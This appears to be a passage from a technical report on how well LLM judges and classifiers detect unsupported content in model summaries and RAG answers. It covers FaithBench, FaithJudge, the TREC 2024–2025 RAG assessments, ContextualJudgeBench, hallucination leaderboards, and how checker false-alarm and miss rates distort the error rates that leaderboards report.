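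These scores are close to guessing because of how the researchers chose the summaries. They ran five detectors on a larger collection and kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are on everything else. Checkers that weren't used in the selection had a fairer test, but the same summaries are probably difficult for them too.

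The selection also makes the answering models look worse. In FaithBench, 40% of the GPT-4o summaries had an unwanted error, but that rate should not be expected on ordinary articles. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases so that annotators wouldn't spend time on errors that software already catches, and they warn that their rankings hold only for such cases.

Tamber and colleagues compared FaithBench with three easier collections. They left out the benign and questionable summaries this time, so the FaithBench scores differ from the earlier ones. The table shows balanced accuracy for GPT-4o, a large version of MiniCheck, and HHEM-2.1-Open, a small classifier from the software company Vectara.

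| Checker | AggreFact (older summarisers) | RAGTruth (summaries only) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B, claim by claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
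| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored between 80% and 85% on whole summaries in the three ordinary collections. These scores are a more useful guide than its FaithBench score to what a good checker of that period could do.

Splitting the summaries into claims raised all three checkers' scores on FaithBench and lowered eight of the other nine scores. A likely reason is that splitting gives a checker more chances to flag an error, so it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. This helps on FaithBench, where most mistakes are misses. Bao and colleagues broke down the mistakes of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% were unwanted errors that the detector labeled consistent. On easier text, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra errors caught. The GPT-4o rows also use different prompts, so splitting isn't the only difference between them.

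### Showing the judge errors that people have marked

The best checker in that comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, reached 68.8% on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues raised its score to 84.0% with a method called FaithJudge. Before the model assesses a summary, FaithJudge gives it the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them, the labels, and the related parts of the article.

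The results for all 750 summaries show how each kind fared:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 176 |

FaithJudge missed 19% of the unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones, which gives the 84.0%. But it passed 60% of the benign ones, all of which a strict groundedness check should flag. So even with marked examples of errors, it was about three times as likely to miss a benign addition as an unwanted error. Some of these misses may be reasonable if the goal is to flag what people would object to, since the annotators called these additions benign.

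FaithJudge can't check an answer about a new document until people have marked errors in other answers about that document. This suits a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles, but not a company's help desk. The marked examples may also help partly by showing which details in a particular article are easy to get wrong. Some FaithBench passages deliberately combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, and an example of one model confusing them can help the judge detect the same error in the next summary.

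### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC

TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, provides a much larger comparison on ordinary system output. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, participants' systems had to cite passages for each sentence they wrote. For *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), trained human assessors and GPT-4o both compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and rated the support as full, partial or none.

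For 6,742 sentences, the assessors worked from scratch. For another 4,165, on different topics, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, which Thakur and colleagues call post-editing. The table gives the share of all sentences in each combination:

| Human label | GPT-4o label | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| None | Partial | 15.1% | 8.5% |
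| None | Full | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| Partial | None | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Partial | Partial | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Partial | Full | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Full | None | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Full | Partial | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Full | Full | 30.4% | 37.5% |

GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of the sentences judged from scratch. They would have agreed on about 34% by chance, given how often each used each label. GPT-4o was more generous, giving a higher label than the assessor for 31% of sentences and a lower one for 13%.

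A strict groundedness check passes a sentence only if its source fully supports it. By this standard, GPT-4o passed 27% of the sentences that the assessors working from scratch would have failed, and failed 25% of those they would have passed. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 74%, if the assessors' labels are correct.

Exact agreement rose to 72% with post-editing, in which people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They may have deferred to it, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was right more often. The topics also differed.

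To check who was right when the labels differed, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences without help. In the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sentences and with the original assessor on 31%. In the second, the figures were 52% and 37%. These results are a good reason not to treat the assessors' labels as the truth, but they don't show that GPT-4o is reliable, because one person's labels also contain errors and this person still didn't agree with GPT-4o on about half the sentences. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o more consistently than the person did, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

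GPT-4o and the assessors made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes treated similar terms as equivalent, such as police and security specialists. It also rated sentences as fully supported without checking the end of them, where the invented population appears in the Paris answer. The assessors overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes rated sentences as fully supported when the passage didn't support them at all, and Thakur and colleagues suspect they were relying on what they already knew about the topic.

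Some disagreements between the assessor and GPT-4o are hard to settle. One answer stated that Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a break-up. The assessor chose no support and GPT-4o chose partial support. Partial support seems the better label because the passage covers half of the sentence.

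GPT-4o was much better at comparing whole systems than at judging single answers. Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. For each system's average score, τ between GPT-4o and the assessors working from scratch was 0.88 to 0.89, so they ordered about 94% of the pairs alike. For scores on individual topics, τ was 0.47 to 0.54, or about 75% of pairs. Errors partly cancel out over hundreds of sentences, so a judge that is good enough to choose between two systems can still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is safe to show.

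*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 track repeated the exercise with longer questions and a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. Its examples show that a sentence can be labelled as partially supported, and earn half a point, when a groundedness check would have to fail it. In one example, an answer claims that Jackie Robinson's example still resonates although inequality persists, citing a passage that mentions him in a list of athletes who broke racial barriers.

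### Choosing the better of two answers

Developers often want to know which of two answers is better, for example when testing a new prompt. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench for this kind of comparison. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, along with their sources. In one pair, both answers correctly name the team with the first pick in the 2015 NBA draft, but one also claims that the Lakers had the first pick in 2018, which the source doesn't mention.

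The judge sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and has to choose correctly both times. A judge that guesses will do so 25% of the time. OpenAI's o1 had the best overall result, 55.3%, but that figure includes tests of whether a judge can spot the more complete or more concise answer. The tests of support and of refusals are more relevant here:

| Checker | More faithful answer | More faithful summary | Correct refusal over an invented answer |
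|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 58.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 83.2% | 70.4% | 20.4% |

When judging only whether the source supported a claim, o1 and the far smaller MiniCheck did about equally well on answers, and MiniCheck did better than o1 on summaries. The summaries were harder to check, perhaps partly because their sources were much longer, averaging 1,754 tokens against 414 for the answers.

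The last column tests questions that the source can't answer, with one reply that correctly declines and another that makes something up. No general model in the study consistently picked the refusal in more than 52% of pairs, even though its instructions put correct refusals first. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a known preference among judge models for replies with concrete content. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between two prompts could end up with the one that produces more invented answers. MiniCheck probably scored low because a refusal contains nothing for a source to support.

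### Newer judges and kinds of error

General models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and o1 came out in 2024. But in Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 beat MiniCheck by less than five points, a modest lead for a model that costs so much more to run.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with human raters on a policy assistant for students. Both scored answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness, and GPT-5.4 saw the same retrieved text as the model that wrote the answers. The average scores were close, at 1.667 for GPT-5.4 and 1.632 for the raters. But agreement on individual answers was only 0.40, measured by a weighted kappa where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averages can match even when there are many errors in opposite directions, as the TREC results also suggest. However, kappa tends to be low when most answers get the same score, and the study covered only one small system.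 The result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5.4 in general.

Scores for individual types of error vary far more than the averages. GPT-4o was far better at identifying added details than reversed causes, and RT4CHART missed most contradictions. An invented population is therefore probably among the easier errors for a judge that has the source to catch. FaithJudge's results suggest that this doesn't hold for additions that are true or widely believed, and many of the details that models add are.

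### How often models add something

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard is the best-known attempt to measure how often models add unsupported content. It began in 2023 with about 1,000 mostly short articles. By 2025 the leading models had similar scores, and in November Vectara relaunched the leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara keeps the articles secret so that developers can't train models on them.

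The prompt tells each model to summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information given, and includes the rules "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards this rate, but the board reports them separately because a model could improve its rate by declining the hard articles.

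At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was much more capable and had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and for technical ones, such as a manual for a signal processor. All these models predate 2026, so the figures are only a baseline for current models.

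These rates are the percentage of summaries that contain at least one unsupported claim. If 10% of a model's summaries do, and each summary makes 20 claims whose errors are independent, only about one claim in 190 is unsupported. A model that writes longer summaries will tend to have a higher rate even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

Tamber and colleagues run a second leaderboard with FaithJudge. It covers questions and structured records as well as summaries, and its results show how much the task matters. The table gives the share of answers with an error:

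| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | Answers to questions | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% |

Over all four tasks, the rates for a later selection of 12 models ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). These rates are probably higher than the same models' rates in everyday use, because FaithBench consists of hard cases and, for the RAGTruth tasks, the researchers kept only the sources that at least one of the original six models had got wrong.

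### Why leaderboards disagree

Leaderboards disagree partly because they count different things as errors. In FaithBench, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had an unwanted error, which tied it for third place among the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign additions, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. About a fifth of its summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. Such a model will rank higher on a leaderboard that allows true background information than on one that counts it as an error.

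Leaderboards also use different checkers. Vectara's relies on one classifier. The original version of Google's FACTS Grounding, which tests responses based on long documents, combined the verdicts of three judge models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to reduce the risk that a judge would favour its own answers. Galileo's Hallucination Index, which uses only GPT-4o as its checker, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best proprietary model.

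Tamber and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the judge. Three models wrote answers to the same 511 tasks, and then each of the three judged all the answers using FaithJudge's examples. The table gives the share of answers flagged:

| Answers written by | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
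| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini is more than three times as high with the strictest judge as with the most lenient, even though they judged the same answers. The judges' balanced accuracies differed by at most about five points on each of the four tasks. All three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, so the larger differences between models remain when the judge changes, but the top two models swap places when Gemini is the judge.

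Agreement with human rankings is also uncertain. Tamber and colleagues compared how Vectara's original board and human labels ranked the ten FaithBench models. They report that the board put 16 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with six for FaithJudge. But the ranks in Bao and colleagues' paper give only five reversed pairs for the Vectara board. The two papers combined the annotators' labels differently and may have used different versions of the board. With only 75 summaries per model, such small changes can easily reorder models with similar rates.

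### When the checker errs as often as the model

A measured rate mixes the model's errors with the checker's. If *r* is the true share of flawed summaries, *m* the checker's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent summaries in FaithBench. If it did the same everywhere, a model that never made a mistake would still have a measured error rate of 13%. The FaithJudge board shows rates of about 6%, so the judge must raise fewer false alarms on most of its other material. This means that nobody can use the judge's error rates from one test set to correct the results on another.

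Solving the formula for *r* gives (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). The table applies this to the lowest rate at Vectara's relaunch and to Gemini 3 Pro's, using error rates chosen for illustration:

| False alarms | Misses | True rate if the board shows 3.3% | True rate if the board shows 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
| 0% | 60% | 8.3% | 34.0% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.4% | 13.8% |
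| 3% | 60% | 0.8% | 28.6% |

A 3% false-alarm rate would be excellent for any checker in this field, yet it would account for nearly all of the 3.3%. Readers could then learn very little from the figure about how often the model adds something. Testing more articles wouldn't solve this, because the checker's error rate would stay the same. With 7,700 articles, chance already accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

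In every row, the model with the higher measured rate also has the higher true rate, but this holds only if the checker has the same error rates on both models' writing. Suppose it wrongly flags 13% of the sound summaries from a model that rewords heavily and none from a model that copies whole phrases, and misses 20% of the flawed ones from both. Measured rates of 13.6% and 3.3% would then correspond to true rates of about 0.9% and 4.1%, reversing the order. This is a real risk for classifiers in general, since Kumar and colleagues' small classifier was close to guessing on heavily reworded news summaries. Vectara's announcement doesn't test whether the problem affects this leaderboard. The published accuracy figures for HHEM don't show this either, because most are for version 2.1, while dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a vendor's page about the leaderboard, lists version 2.3 as the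 current detector.

A developer who needs a trustworthy rate can have people read a sample of the flagged summaries and a sample of those that passed. The estimate is then

true rate ≈ flagged share × share of flags confirmed + passed share × share of passes found flawed

Suppose a checker flags 3.3% of a model's summaries. Careful readers confirm 70 of 100 flags and find errors in 6 of 300 summaries that passed. The estimated share of summaries with errors is then 0.033 × 0.70 + 0.967 × 0.02, or about 4.2%. Errors that the checker missed make up nearly half of that estimate. They also account for most of its uncertainty, because 6 in 300 is compatible with an error rate among passed summaries of anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts the overall rate between about 3% and 6.5%. Reading more of the summaries that passed would narrow that range, although most of them will contain no errors.
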